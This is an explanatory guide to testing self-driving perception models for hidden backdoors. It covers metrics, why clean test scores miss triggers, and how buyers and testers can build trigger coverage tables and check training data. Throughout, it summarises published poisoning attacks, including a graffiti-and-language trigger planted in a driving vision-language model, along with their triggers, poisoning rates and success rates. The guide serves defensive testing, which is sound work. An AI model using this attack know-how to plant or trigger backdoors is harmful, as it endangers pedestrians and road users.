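# Testing autonomous-driving perception models for hidden backdoors

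## What a backdoor in a perception model is and why clean test scores miss it

A self-driving car's perception model is the software that turns readings from its cameras and other sensors into a description of which objects are on or near the road, where they are and how fast they are moving. It is nearly always one or more neural networks trained on large collections of labelled recordings. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has hidden in such a model. The model works normally until a particular condition, called the trigger, appears in the scene, and then it does what the attacker intended, such as leaving a pedestrian out of its output. The trigger may be an object, a pattern, a material, an arrangement of things or a movement.

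Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, adding or altering a small share of the training examples, but someone with access to the training code or the finished weights can also plant one. Anyone who buys a model, or trains one on data that outsiders collected, has reason to ask whether it contains a backdoor. Checking the model's score on a test set usually won't reveal one.

### From sensor readings to a list of objects

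Cameras produce images, while LiDAR, a spinning laser scanner, produces a point cloud, the set of points where its laser pulses hit something. Much of the research on driving perception uses nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) describes the dataset as 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded by cars with six cameras covering the full circle, one LiDAR and five radars. Two frames per second are labelled. The validation part, on which researchers usually report their scores, has only 150 scenes and 6,019 labelled frames.

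An object detector turns this input into a list of objects, each with a class ("car", "pedestrian"), a box and a confidence between 0 and 1. The box is a rectangle in a camera image. In 3D detection it is a block measured in metres, with a heading and often a velocity. Lane detectors return lines or curves instead of boxes. Vision-language models, a newer family, take the camera images and a written question and answer in words. The planner, the software that picks the car's path, works from these outputs, so an undetected pedestrian is one "the planner will not brake for", as Deniz and Koçyiğit put it.

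Most detectors first produce raw predictions, a large set of candidate boxes, many of which overlap around the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest confidence, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the best of the remaining boxes until none are left. In a face-detection example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this reduces 60 raw detections to 2. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), most detectors built on convolutional networks still need this step, but some newer designs, including YOLO26, can output one box per object directly. A tester who receives only the final list of boxes doesn't see the discarded candidates, which some backdoor detection methods use.

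### Mean average precision and attack success rate

Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for how well a detector finds and labels objects, depends on a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) uses a common rule, mAP@50, which requires the area shared by the predicted and true boxes to be at least half of the total area they cover. The nuScenes rule instead requires the centres of the two boxes to lie within a set distance of each other on the ground, and the score is averaged over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

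Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector returns five pedestrian boxes. In order of falling confidence they are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of pedestrians found so far. Going down the list, precision stands at 1, 1 and 0.75 when the detector finds its first, second and third pedestrian. It never finds the fourth. The average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. If the same detector scores 0.90 on cars and there are no other classes, its mAP is the mean of the two, about 0.79. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve.)

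The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs, meaning sensor recordings that contain the trigger, on which the model does what the attacker intended. For example, if a backdoor is meant to hide pedestrians and the detector misses 180 of them in 200 triggered recordings with one pedestrian each, the ASR is 90%. What counts as success depends on the attack. *CIS-BA* (2025), which studies a backdoor triggered by relations between objects, reports one ASR for people the detector mislabels and another for people it misses. It also reports a false trigger rate, the share of frames without the trigger on which the attack activates anyway.

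An attack success rate (ASR) also needs a baseline. If a model without a backdoor misses 12 of the same 200 pedestrians because they are far away or the trigger object covers them, then about 6 percentage points of the 90% ASR probably have nothing to do with a backdoor.

### The formal definition

Write f for the model under test and g for a sound model that does the same job. Let x be a clean input, a recording without the trigger, and T(x) the same recording with the trigger added. Then f has a backdoor if

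- f(x) ≈ g(x) on clean inputs, and
- f(T(x)) = y\* on triggered inputs, where y\* is the output the attacker chose.

*Phantasia* (2026) uses a stricter form of the same two conditions, with the correct answer in place of g(x). The looser form suits driving better, because all detectors make ordinary mistakes, including backdoored ones. In driving, y\* is also usually more than a single label. It can be the true list of objects with one pedestrian missing, the true list with a cyclist changed to a car, or a list full of cars that don't exist. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines ASR for detectors as the fraction of triggered inputs on which the desired misbehaviour occurs.

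A clean mAP measures only how f behaves on clean inputs, where the attacker wants it to do well. It doesn't measure how the same weights behave on triggered inputs. For their experiments in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled 216 backdoored detectors across two detector designs and two image datasets, keeping only models with an mAP above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. Because they discarded the failed attempts, the count doesn't show how easily an attack succeeds. It does show that a model can have a respectable clean score and still fail almost completely under the trigger, and that this is not just a fluke.

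What a tester can learn beyond clean scores depends on their access. With black-box access, the tester can only feed the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also read its weights and internal features. Abbasi and colleagues also distinguish testers by whether they have access to the training data. This matters in practice because a buyer may receive all the weights but no training images. The literature also applies "black-box" and "white-box" to attackers. A "black-box attack" is one whose attacker knows little or nothing about the victim's model, whatever access the tester has.

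### Adversarial examples and ordinary failures

A carefully computed pattern can fool a detector that nobody has tampered with. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies such adversarial examples as evasion attacks because the attacker changes only the input, after training is over. Under NIST's classification, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both training and test data, although an attacker who controls the training code can plant the backdoor that way instead.

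To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for an input change that makes the existing model fail. A backdoor trigger works because the model was trained to respond to it, so the trigger can be an ordinary object, and there is no particular reason to expect an independently trained model to react to it. Abbasi and colleagues also describe hybrid attacks that need both a tampered model and a perturbation computed at test time. Models without backdoors have adversarial examples too, so a tester who finds an input change that makes a model fail has not necessarily found a backdoor.

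Rare scenes also cause failures, without any attacker. When Deniz and Koçyiğit queried an image-segmentation model with the word "person", it marked figures on billboards as well as people on the road, so they switched to "pedestrian". A detector with a fixed list of ten classes cannot report an eleventh. Such failures are usually gradual. The model's results get worse as scenes become less familiar, and more training data of the right kind helps.

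A backdoor causes failures that depend on its trigger. The failure disappears when testers remove the trigger and leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and adding the trigger to a hundred unrelated scenes causes the failure in most of them. This does not prove intent, because a model can learn a shortcut from its training data that behaves the same way but that no attacker plans to exploit.

### How rarely a clean test contains the trigger

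One might hope that a large enough test set would contain the trigger by luck. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one frame per million, and the test set has 100,000 frames. The average number of triggered frames is then 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1. If the frames are independent, the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Nine out of ten test sets never contain the trigger. The chance that it appears in the 6,019 validation frames of nuScenes is about 0.6%. A tester would need roughly three million frames to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

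Real frames are not independent, which makes a test set even less likely to contain the trigger. A 20-second scene with two labelled frames a second gives 40 pictures of much the same street, so a trigger on a wall in one of them is probably in many. If triggered frames come in runs of 20 and still make up one frame in a million, 100,000 frames contain 0.005 runs on average, and the chance of even one falls to about half a percent.

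Even if a few triggered frames got into the test set by chance, they would barely change the score. Suppose a test set of 100,000 frames included ten triggered ones and the model failed on all ten. The share of frames handled correctly would change by 0.01 percentage points. If the model also fails on 5% of frames for ordinary reasons, the standard error of that share is about 0.07 points, seven times the effect. mAP is no more sensitive, since the nuScenes validation set has roughly 122,000 labelled objects in range and missing ten of them would hardly change the third decimal.

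This dilution is tolerable up to a point for an ordinary fault, because a failure that is rare in a representative test is about as rare on the road, and its risk falls with its frequency. A backdoor can be triggered far more often on the road than in the test, because the attacker decides where and when the trigger appears and can put it at the same junction every morning.

### The graffiti and language study

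In April 2026 Wang, Liang and colleagues reported, in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, a backdoor that seemed to improve a model's performance on clean data. They attacked DriveVLM, a vision-language model that answers written questions about the views from six cameras. The trigger has two parts meant to work together: graffiti on a wall in the scene, and a question in a language other than the usual English, such as Chinese. When both are present, the model includes text chosen by the attacker in its answer. Wang and colleagues poisoned 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training data, and also tested each part of the trigger alone.

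| Trigger | Model | ASR at 2.5% poisoning | at 5% | at 10% | Mean ASR | Mean false activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and language | Base | 75% | 85% | 100% | 86.67% | 0.19% |
| Graffiti and language | Large | 75% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Graffiti alone | Base | 10% | 15% | 65% | 30% | 0.86% |
| Graffiti alone | Large | 5% | 10% | 20% | 11.67% | 2.05% |
| Language alone | Base | 60% | 95% | 100% | 85% | 0.36% |
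| Language alone | Large | 95% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 0% |

(The abstract gives an ASR of 90% at 10% poisoning. That 90% is the mean over the three rates on the larger model.)

Switching the language accounts for most of the attack's success, and on the larger model the switch works better without the graffiti. The study is therefore weaker evidence about triggers in the street than its title suggests, and its model outputs sentences rather than bounding boxes. The samples also look small. Every ASR is a multiple of 5%, as one would expect if each came from 20 triggered questions. In that case, 75% means 15 out of 20, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Still, the attack clearly works, and the arithmetic above applies to it. The full trigger never appears in a validation set with only English questions, so adding more frames would not reveal the backdoor.

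Some clean scores rose and others fell. BLEU-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 62.03 to between 63.50 and 65.48 on the smaller model and from 57.07 to a mean of 63.56 on the larger one. ROUGE-L and CIDEr, which also measure agreement with the reference, fell on both models. ROUGE-L fell from 71.98 to about 70 on the smaller model and from 70.72 to a mean of 69.10 on the larger one.

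The gains that Wang and colleagues report probably come from the training recipe, rather than from poisoned examples training the model to ignore irrelevant detail, as they suggest. Their scores for the model "without attack" are identical, on all four measures the two papers share, to those that *Multi-Frame, Lightweight & Efficient Vision-Language Models for Question Answering in Autonomous Driving* (Gopalkrishnan, Greer and Trivedi, 2024) reports for the original model. That model used a different image encoder and training schedule, so the backdoor is not the only difference between the models being compared. Wang and colleagues also tested three older attacks on the smaller model, and each of them likewise raised BLEU-1 and lowered ROUGE-L and CIDEr at every poisoning rate, so the shift does not depend on a particular trigger.

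### Validation that looks for a drop in performance

So the study does not establish that a backdoor improves a model. But a check that flags a model only when its BLEU score falls would have passed every one of these backdoored models.

A drop in clean test scores can also be misleading. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) poisoned 16 of the 3,260 frames on which they fine-tuned a LiDAR detector, and the detector then reported pedestrians and cyclists with the trigger as cars in 73% of cases. Its clean mAP dropped by 6.1 points, from 63.6 to 57.5, but a comparison model, fine-tuned in the same way with a random ball of points as its trigger, dropped by 7.7 points. Parsons and Li attribute most of the loss to the fine-tuning itself. They trained each model only once, so the difference between the two drops may be due to chance.

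A drop in the clean score is therefore a reason to investigate how the model was trained, but a model that shows no drop could still have a backdoor. Many testers cannot measure a drop at all. A company that buys a finished detector often has only a minimum mAP from a specification to compare it with, and a backdoored model can meet that minimum. When a comparison is possible, the reference model needs the same design, training schedule and test data, and it should be trained several times to show how much the score varies between runs.

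Even a perfect comparison of this kind covers only clean inputs. Triggered inputs need their own test set and score. Ten failures among 100,000 frames barely change the overall score, but on a separate set of ten triggered frames they give an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. To build such a set, the tester has to add triggers to scenes, which means deciding beforehand what an attacker might use.

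## Which triggers and failures the tests must cover

Testers can draw candidates from published attacks, since each comes with a trigger, a failure and a measured result. They can organize these into a coverage table in which each row pairs one kind of attack with the test that would expose it. The table classifies attacks by sensor and task, kind of trigger, and kind of failure. It doesn't separate them by how the attacker planted the backdoor, so a LiDAR backdoor planted with correctly labelled examples belongs in the same row as one planted with false labels.

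For the published attacks below, six sensor-and-task combinations are enough: object detection, lane detection and segmentation from cameras, object detection from LiDAR, detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR, and vision-language models. (Segmentation means giving every pixel of an image a class.) The trigger can be something placed on the road, a patch on a surface, a reflective material, an arrangement of several objects, an optical effect or a movement. The failures also come to six:

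- Misclassification: the model finds a pedestrian but calls it a stop sign.
- Disappearance: the pedestrian is missing from the output.
- Phantom object: the model reports a car on an empty road.
- Scene-wide corruption: one trigger spoils the output for the whole scene, including objects far away from it.
- Shifted lane: the lane is in the output but in the wrong place. A box of the wrong size or position belongs here too.
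- Delayed output: the answer may be right, but it comes late.

These failures need separate tests because they lead to different accidents and because a score designed for one can miss another. For example, a test that counts missed cars does not penalize a detector for reporting cars that aren't there.

### Cones and mud on the road

The oldest attack in the table uses two traffic cones, one upright and one on its side, placed close together in the adjacent lane near the boundary. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They tested four lane detectors on TuSimple, a public set of highway images. On 50 images with the cones edited in, the backdoored detectors predicted a direction of travel that was wrong by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees on average, depending on the detector. Detectors without a backdoor were off by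 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on the same images, so the cones alone did not cause the larger errors. Few of the later studies give such a baseline.

Han and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of about 96%, but they prefer to measure the angle because two attacks with the same ASR can turn a car by very different amounts. They also tried the attack on two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and ran into trees at the roadside. Han and colleagues give no success rate for these demonstrations.

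The tester should copy the trigger into the table exactly, including the fallen cone and the position. This backdoored model could easily pass a test that uses one upright cone in the middle of the lane.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, edited a small patch of brown mud into the picture and tried to cause three failures: every lane disappears, every lane shifts sideways by 60 pixels, or the lanes rotate by 9 degrees. On CULane, a dataset of mostly city traffic, the attack success rate was between 65% and 82% across four detectors, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points. On TuSimple, the attack success rate was higher, between 72% and 97%.

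For disappearance, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of lanes that vanish. For the other two failures, it is the share of lane points that fall within 20 pixels of the attacker's target positions. A lane rotated by 9 degrees hardly moves near its pivot, so even a detector without a backdoor would place some points there close enough to count as successes. Testers would do better to measure the shift in metres on the ground, at the distances the planner uses.

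Liao and colleagues tested physical triggers by photographing real cones 100 times on closed roads, by day and by night. One backdoored detector, LaneATT, shifted the lanes with an attack success rate (ASR) of 57%. The same type of detector had reached 74% on CULane images with mud edited in. Because the trigger also changed from mud to cones, the difference doesn't isolate the effect of using real triggers instead of edited ones.

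### Signs and patches on other vehicles

An attacker can also mount the trigger on a car. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) coated an 8-by-12-inch metal plate with titanium dioxide paint, which scatters LiDAR pulses strongly in all directions, and disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sign in the rear window. The backdoored detectors then reported a much smaller bounding box for the car. They were trained on KITTI, a public driving dataset, and tested on about 500 real recordings with the plate at various distances and angles. The attack success rate (ASR) was 94% for two LiDAR detectors, 90% for a third and 96% for MVX-Net, which fuses LiDAR with a camera.

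The effective sample was probably smaller than 500. Many of the rates equal a whole number divided by 49 or 51 (95.91% is 47/49, and 78.43% is 40/51), which suggests that each came from about 50 cars. If so, the true rate behind the 96% could be between 86% and 99.5%.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also replaced the painted plate with other materials, much as a tester would use control objects, the harmless look-alikes of a trigger. On the fusion detector, copper set off the failure 78% of the time, aluminium 37%, and three signs printed on paper 46% to 51%. The researchers conclude that looking similar is not enough, which seems right for the full effect. But a tester should still be concerned when a control object sets off the failure about half the time. Rear windows normally return few LiDAR points, so the model may have learned to respond to almost anything flat in that spot. Such a sign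 might also shrink some boxes in a detector without a backdoor, but one can't tell without measuring how often that happens. Either way, the table should list "flat object in the rear window" as the trigger, with titanium dioxide as one version of it.

An attacker can fool a fusion detector by altering only the camera images. In *BadFusion* (2024), Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues edited a single-colour patch of 15 by 15 pixels into KITTI camera images and left the LiDAR data untouched. Three fusion detectors reported shrunken boxes for the marked cars, with an ASR of 91% to 95%. On clean data, MVX-Net lost about 5 points of mean average precision (mAP), while the other two gained slightly. An older version of the attack had an ASR of only 5% to 8% on one of these detectors, which is a rough measure of how often boxes shrink for ordinary reasons.

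Testers therefore still need to test each sensor in a fusion detector. They need one row for triggers aimed at the camera, one for triggers aimed at the LiDAR, and probably one for objects that affect both.

### Umbrellas and red cars

Some triggers consist entirely of ordinary things. In *CIS-BA*, the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead, which makes the detector either miss the person or report a stop sign. The two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, were trained on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested on phone videos of real people. In three videos where the umbrella kept changing position, the average attack success rate was between 95% and 98%. When the umbrella was visible but in the wrong position, the attack still succeeded in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames on average, and in 11% for one detector in one video.

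The thousands of frames come from only a few scenes, all shot with a fixed camera from 5.5 metres away. In a separate video, where the umbrella stayed in position and the distance ranged from 1 to 17 metres, the attack success rate was still at least 96%. But a car at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop, so the study does not show whether the backdoor works at the distances where a missed detection matters most.

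A clean validation score can hide triggered failures because few of the images show the trigger. In one real example, about 1.5% of the MS-COCO training images showed it. If the 5,000 validation images resemble them, about 75 of them did too, yet the mAP fell by less than one point.

A backdoor can also require both a trigger and a condition. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) made segmentation models mislabel a car as road only if it was red and carried a small mark that looked printed. The attack success rate was 90% to 92%. All the tests used edited images, in this case from BDD100K, a large set of American driving scenes.

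Suppose a tester puts the right mark on cars of all colours, and one in ten is red. If the attack succeeds on 90% of the red cars and none of the others, the overall ASR is 9%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary errors. The tester should therefore break the results down by colour, time of day, weather and other conditions. For any suspicious pair, such as the mark and the colour red, the tester should run tests with both present, each one alone, and neither.

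Without the colour condition, Zhang and colleagues could make the model label cars as road with an ASR of 94%. The ASR was 75% for people, 41% for riders and about 1% for trains, which are rare in the data. A tester therefore can't infer much about pedestrians from a result for cars, even with the same kind of mark and the same target label.

The same study is the only one in the table that tests phantom objects, which are patches of empty road that the model labels as cars. The ASR was 96% to 98% across three models. One of them, PSPNet, lost 8 to 10 points of clean mean intersection over union (mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and true areas) in three of the four basic attacks. Comparison with a good reference model would have revealed this drop. Zhang and colleagues describe the models' clean performance as largely preserved, which is fair for the other two.

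### Late answers and coordinated cars

A backdoor can make a vision-language model give needlessly long answers. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds faint reflections of objects such as bicycles and buses to front-camera images from DriveLM, a dataset of questions about driving scenes. When the reflection is present, the backdoored model starts its answer with a pointless story or a fake update notice. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the added text.

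In one case the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. Liu and colleagues count words rather than seconds, and the danger of a longer answer depends on the hardware and on whether the car waits for the full answer. At 50 words a second, the 52 extra words would take about one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. A tester should time the whole path from camera frame to usable output, and include the slowest cases as well as the average.

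The paths of other vehicles can also be a trigger, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) show in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. In their main example, the victim suddenly turns left when two cars overtake it at the same time. The experiments used the MetaDrive driving simulator and five driving agents that turn a description of the surroundings directly into steering and throttle.

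This attack targets a driving agent, so a perception test could miss it even if every box is correct. Whoever tests the planner is responsible for this row. The attack is still a reason to use whole sequences when testing perception models that combine several frames, because a single image cannot show movement. Chen and colleagues also found that a poisoned agent may react when only one car overtakes, so a test with a single overtaking car is a useful control.

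### The filled-in table

Clean scores appear as "without backdoor → with backdoor" where the study gives both. The rows use different scores and different definitions of ASR, so the numbers aren't comparable across rows.

| Study | Sensor, task and models | Trigger | Failure | Clean score | ASR | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Camera, lanes; four models, TuSimple | Two cones, one fallen | Shifted lane | Direction error with backdoor 0.5–2.8° | About 96%; direction error 18.5–25.7° | Edited images; demonstrations on two real vehicles |
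| Liao and colleagues | Camera, lanes; LaneATT, CULane | Mud | Shifted lane; all lanes disappear | Accuracy 75.0 → 74.2 | 74%; 82% | Edited images |
| Liao and colleagues | Camera, lanes; LaneATT | Cones | Shifted lane | – | 57% | 100 photos of real cones on closed roads |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, *MOBA* | LiDAR, objects; three models, trained on KITTI | Reflective plate in rear window | Shrunken box | mAP about 90 with backdoor | 90–94% | Real recordings |
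| Chaturvedi and colleagues, *BadFusion* | Camera–LiDAR fusion; MVX-Net, KITTI | One-colour patch in camera image | Shrunken box | mAP 93.8 → 88.7 | 95% | Edited images |
| *CIS-BA* | Camera, objects; YOLOv3, MS-COCO | Person under umbrella | Misclassification; disappearance | mAP@50 68.9 → 68.0; 68.6 | 98%; 95% | Phone videos of real people |
| Zhang and colleagues | Camera, segmentation; BDD100K | Mark on a red car | Disappearance | mIoU with backdoor 61–63 | 90–92% | Edited images |
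| Zhang and colleagues | Camera, segmentation; ConvNeXt-T, BDD100K | Mark in the scene | Phantom car | mIoU 63.2 → 62.6 | 98% | Edited images |
| Liu and colleagues | Vision-language; LLaMA-Adapter, DriveLM | Reflection in front camera | Delayed output | Answer score with backdoor 57–58 of 100 | 13–43% | Edited images |
| Chen and colleagues | Driving agent; five agents, MetaDrive | Two cars overtaking together | Sudden turn | Not a perception score | Not a perception failure | Simulator |

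Four of the studies use real objects, and only Han and colleagues let a backdoored model steer a vehicle. The other results show that a model can learn to associate the trigger with the failure, which justifies a row in the table, but they don't show how well the trigger would work on the road.

### What a list of publications leaves out

Combining six sensor-and-task pairings, six kinds of trigger and six kinds of failure gives a grid of 216 cells. Many of these make no sense (a lane detector cannot misclassify a pedestrian, for example), but the perception studies above cover only about a dozen of the rest. An empty cell usually means that nobody has published such an attack, which is not evidence that it would fail.

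Researchers also choose triggers that suit their data. Zhang and colleagues picked red cars because the dataset had enough of them. The umbrella in *CIS-BA* is convenient because MS-COCO already has labels for both people and umbrellas. An attacker with access to a company's own recordings could choose other triggers and would have no reason to disclose them. None of these studies covers attacks on radar, although many cars have it.

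The list of failures has also been incomplete. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work on segmentation backdoors had concentrated on making objects disappear into the background. Their study added wrong object classes, phantom objects and pavement labelled as road. Tests based only on the earlier papers would not have covered any of these.

The table still has little on scene-wide corruption. The closest entry is the attack by Liao and colleagues, which removes every lane at once. The table lists no scene-wide attacks on object detectors, though *CIS-BA* cites an earlier attack whose title includes the phrase "catastrophic overload or blindness". Testers should still check detectors for scene-wide corruption, by counting changes in all the objects in a scene instead of only those near the trigger.

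A more systematic way to fill the gaps is to start from the perception outputs that the car's planner uses. For each output, the tester asks which wrong value would cause harm, and then which cheap, ordinary trigger of each kind an attacker could put within the sensor's range. This produces rows that no paper has suggested, but the list will still be incomplete because there is no practical limit to the possible objects, patterns and combinations.

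Each row should also cover variations of its trigger. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a model that had learned to respond to reflections in the front camera had an ASR of 43% for reflections in that camera and 37% for reflections in the rear camera. Testing a few variations in size, colour and position may therefore reveal a backdoor even if the tester has guessed its exact trigger wrong, but it can miss a backdoor with a narrow condition, like the red car.

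### Ranking the cells

Teams can't test every row equally well, so they need to rank the rows. A simple scheme scores each row from 1 to 3 on each of three factors: how easily an attacker can place the trigger, how severe the failure is, and how exposed the car is. Exposure covers both how often the car is in a situation where the failure would do harm and how often the trigger appears by accident. A trigger shouldn't score low just because it is rare, since an attacker can bring it along.

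For a robotaxi in a city, the scores might look like this:

| Row | Ease of placing | Severity | Exposure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian under umbrella disappears | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Cones or mud shift the lane | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Sign in rear window shrinks a car's box | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Mark in the scene creates a phantom car | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Reflection delays an answer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

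The scores are judgements and would differ for other kinds of vehicle. For a truck that drives only on motorways, the lane row would probably come first, because the truck rarely meets pedestrians. The delayed answer ranks higher if the car waits for the vision-language model before braking, and last if the model only writes explanations for passengers.

Multiplying such scores is crude because it can rank a lethal failure below a nuisance. A lethal failure with a difficult trigger and low exposure gets 1 × 3 × 1 = 3, while a nuisance can get 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. It is safer to give every row with a severity of 3 at least one proper test and use the product only to divide the remaining effort.

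The ranking should not use the published attack success rate (ASR), because it depends heavily on how much of the training data the researchers chose to poison. In the reflection study, the ASR for bicycles and cars was at most 3% when 5% of the images were poisoned, and between 61% and 71% when 20% were. An attacker who wants a stronger effect could poison a larger share than the researchers did.

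### A row for a pedestrian detector

The umbrella ranks first here, so it is a good example of how to turn a published attack into a test. The tester can start with existing recordings from rainy days and compare how often the model misses people with and without umbrellas. This takes little effort, but people in the rain also differ from people in sunshine in other ways, so a difference alone doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

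The test should use pairs of approaches in which the same person crosses the same street in front of an oncoming car, once with the umbrella open overhead and once with it closed. Each approach counts as one observation because its frames are not independent. If the detector never loses the person with the umbrella open but not with it closed in 60 independent pairs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 5% of such pairs (1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%). Sixty pairs would easily catch a backdoor as strong as the published one. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 pairs.

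Here is the full row, turned on its side to fit the page:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | The car does not brake for a chosen pedestrian |
| Sensor and task | Front cameras, pedestrian detection |
| Trigger | Open umbrella held overhead, wider than the person and overlapping the head in the image |
| Failure | Disappearance; misclassification recorded separately |
| Published evidence | *CIS-BA*: people missed in 95–96% of frames at 5.5 metres with the umbrella moving, and in 96–98% at 1 to 17 metres with it steady; real videos, fixed camera |
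| Priority | Ease 3, severity 3, exposure 3 |
| Test inputs | 60 pairs of approaches at distances from 40 to 5 metres, with different people, umbrellas, streets and light |
| Control objects | Open umbrella held to one side; flat board of the same width held overhead |
| Baseline | An independently trained detector on the same recordings |
| Measure | Share of pairs in which the detector loses the person only under the open umbrella, at a distance where the car still has to brake |
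| Requirement | No such pair in 60; after any loss, compare the controls and the baseline, and investigate before release |

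## Checking training data, labels and pretrained models

Testing a model with umbrellas can only find a backdoor triggered by something like an umbrella. A tester who checks the training data, labels and pretrained models for signs of tampering doesn't have to guess the trigger. But the tester needs access to these materials, and each check covers only one stage of the process from recording the driving data to finishing the model.

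### Where a backdoor can enter

*TransCAB* (2022), a study of backdoors triggered by ordinary objects, lists several ways for poisoned images to reach a training set. A firm hired to label the images can tamper with them, an attacker can post them online for a crawler to collect, and an insider can add them directly. Parsons and Li describe an attacker who places an object on cars in streets where recording vehicles drive past, without ever dealing with the developer.

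Many large web datasets are also vulnerable because they are lists of links to images on other people's sites. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, by buying expired domains that it links to. Driving companies rarely train detectors directly on such data, but they often start from models that others have trained on it.

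| Point of entry | Check | Could expose | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded and public driving data | Provenance records, file hashes, review of scenes | Files that someone changed after collection; conspicuous objects | An ordinary-looking trigger that was in the street during recording |
| Outside labelling firm | Relabelling a random sample; search for objects that recur with odd labels | Wrong classes, missing boxes, shifted boxes | Poisoned examples with correct labels |
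| Augmentation | Review of the augmented data; a link from each new example to its source | Damage or triggers that augmentation has multiplied | Anything reviewers can't recognise in the originals either |
| Pretrained backbone | Hash from the publisher; second model with a different backbone | A swapped file; a backdoor in only one backbone | A backdoor that both backbones share |
| Outsourced training | Retraining in-house on the delivered data | A backdoor from the contractor's code or undisclosed data | Poisoning in the delivered data |
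| Stored weight file | Hash recorded at the end of training | Later changes to the file | Earlier changes |

### Provenance records and file hashes

A provenance record shows who recorded a file, where and when, who labelled it and which programs have changed it since. A file hash is a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so a tester can recompute the hashes and compare them with those from the day of collection. For a dataset of web links, this reveals images that a domain's new owner has replaced. The original hashes must be stored where people who can edit the data can't change the hashes.

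A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded. If the trigger was in the street when the scene was filmed, or the labelling firm delivered false labels, the poisoned file will match its hash. The provenance record is still useful then, because once a reviewer finds one poisoned frame, the tester can look up other frames from the same drive, supplier or annotator and check those first.

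### Relabelling a random sample

To check the labels, a tester draws frames at random, has reviewers label them without seeing the original labels, and compares the two. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 0.1% of the images and the sample has 3,000. The chance that it contains at least one poisoned image is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 95%.

Reviewers also have to recognise a poisoned image when they see one. If they recognise a share r of the poisoned images they see, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.001r)^3,000.

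In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well professionals spot poisoned images. They hired 48 annotators from three labelling companies and gave each 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The annotators caught about 92% of the poisoned images when the attack had changed only the labels, but missed over 86% when the labels were correct and the attack had slightly altered the images.

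| Share of poisoned images that reviewers recognise | Chance of catching at least one in 3,000 | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 3,000 |
| 92% (wrong labels) | 94% | 3,300 |
| 14% (correct labels, altered images) | 34% | 21,400 |

Even the 34% is too optimistic, because the annotators also flagged about 9% of the clean images. A sample of 3,000 would therefore produce roughly 270 false alarms and, on average, 0.4 correct ones. At that rate, the annotators were hardly better than flagging images at random. The 92% is also uncertain, since it comes from one attack and three annotators. Driving frames are much larger than CIFAR-10 images and contain many more objects, which could make poisoning easier or harder to see.

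The tester should sample individual frames, although whole scenes are more convenient to review. Suppose an attacker has poisoned all 40 labelled frames in one of the 1,000 nuScenes scenes, which is 0.1% of the dataset. A random sample of 3,000 frames would have about a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned frame. A random sample of 75 whole scenes also contains 3,000 frames, but it would have only a 7.5% chance of including the poisoned scene.

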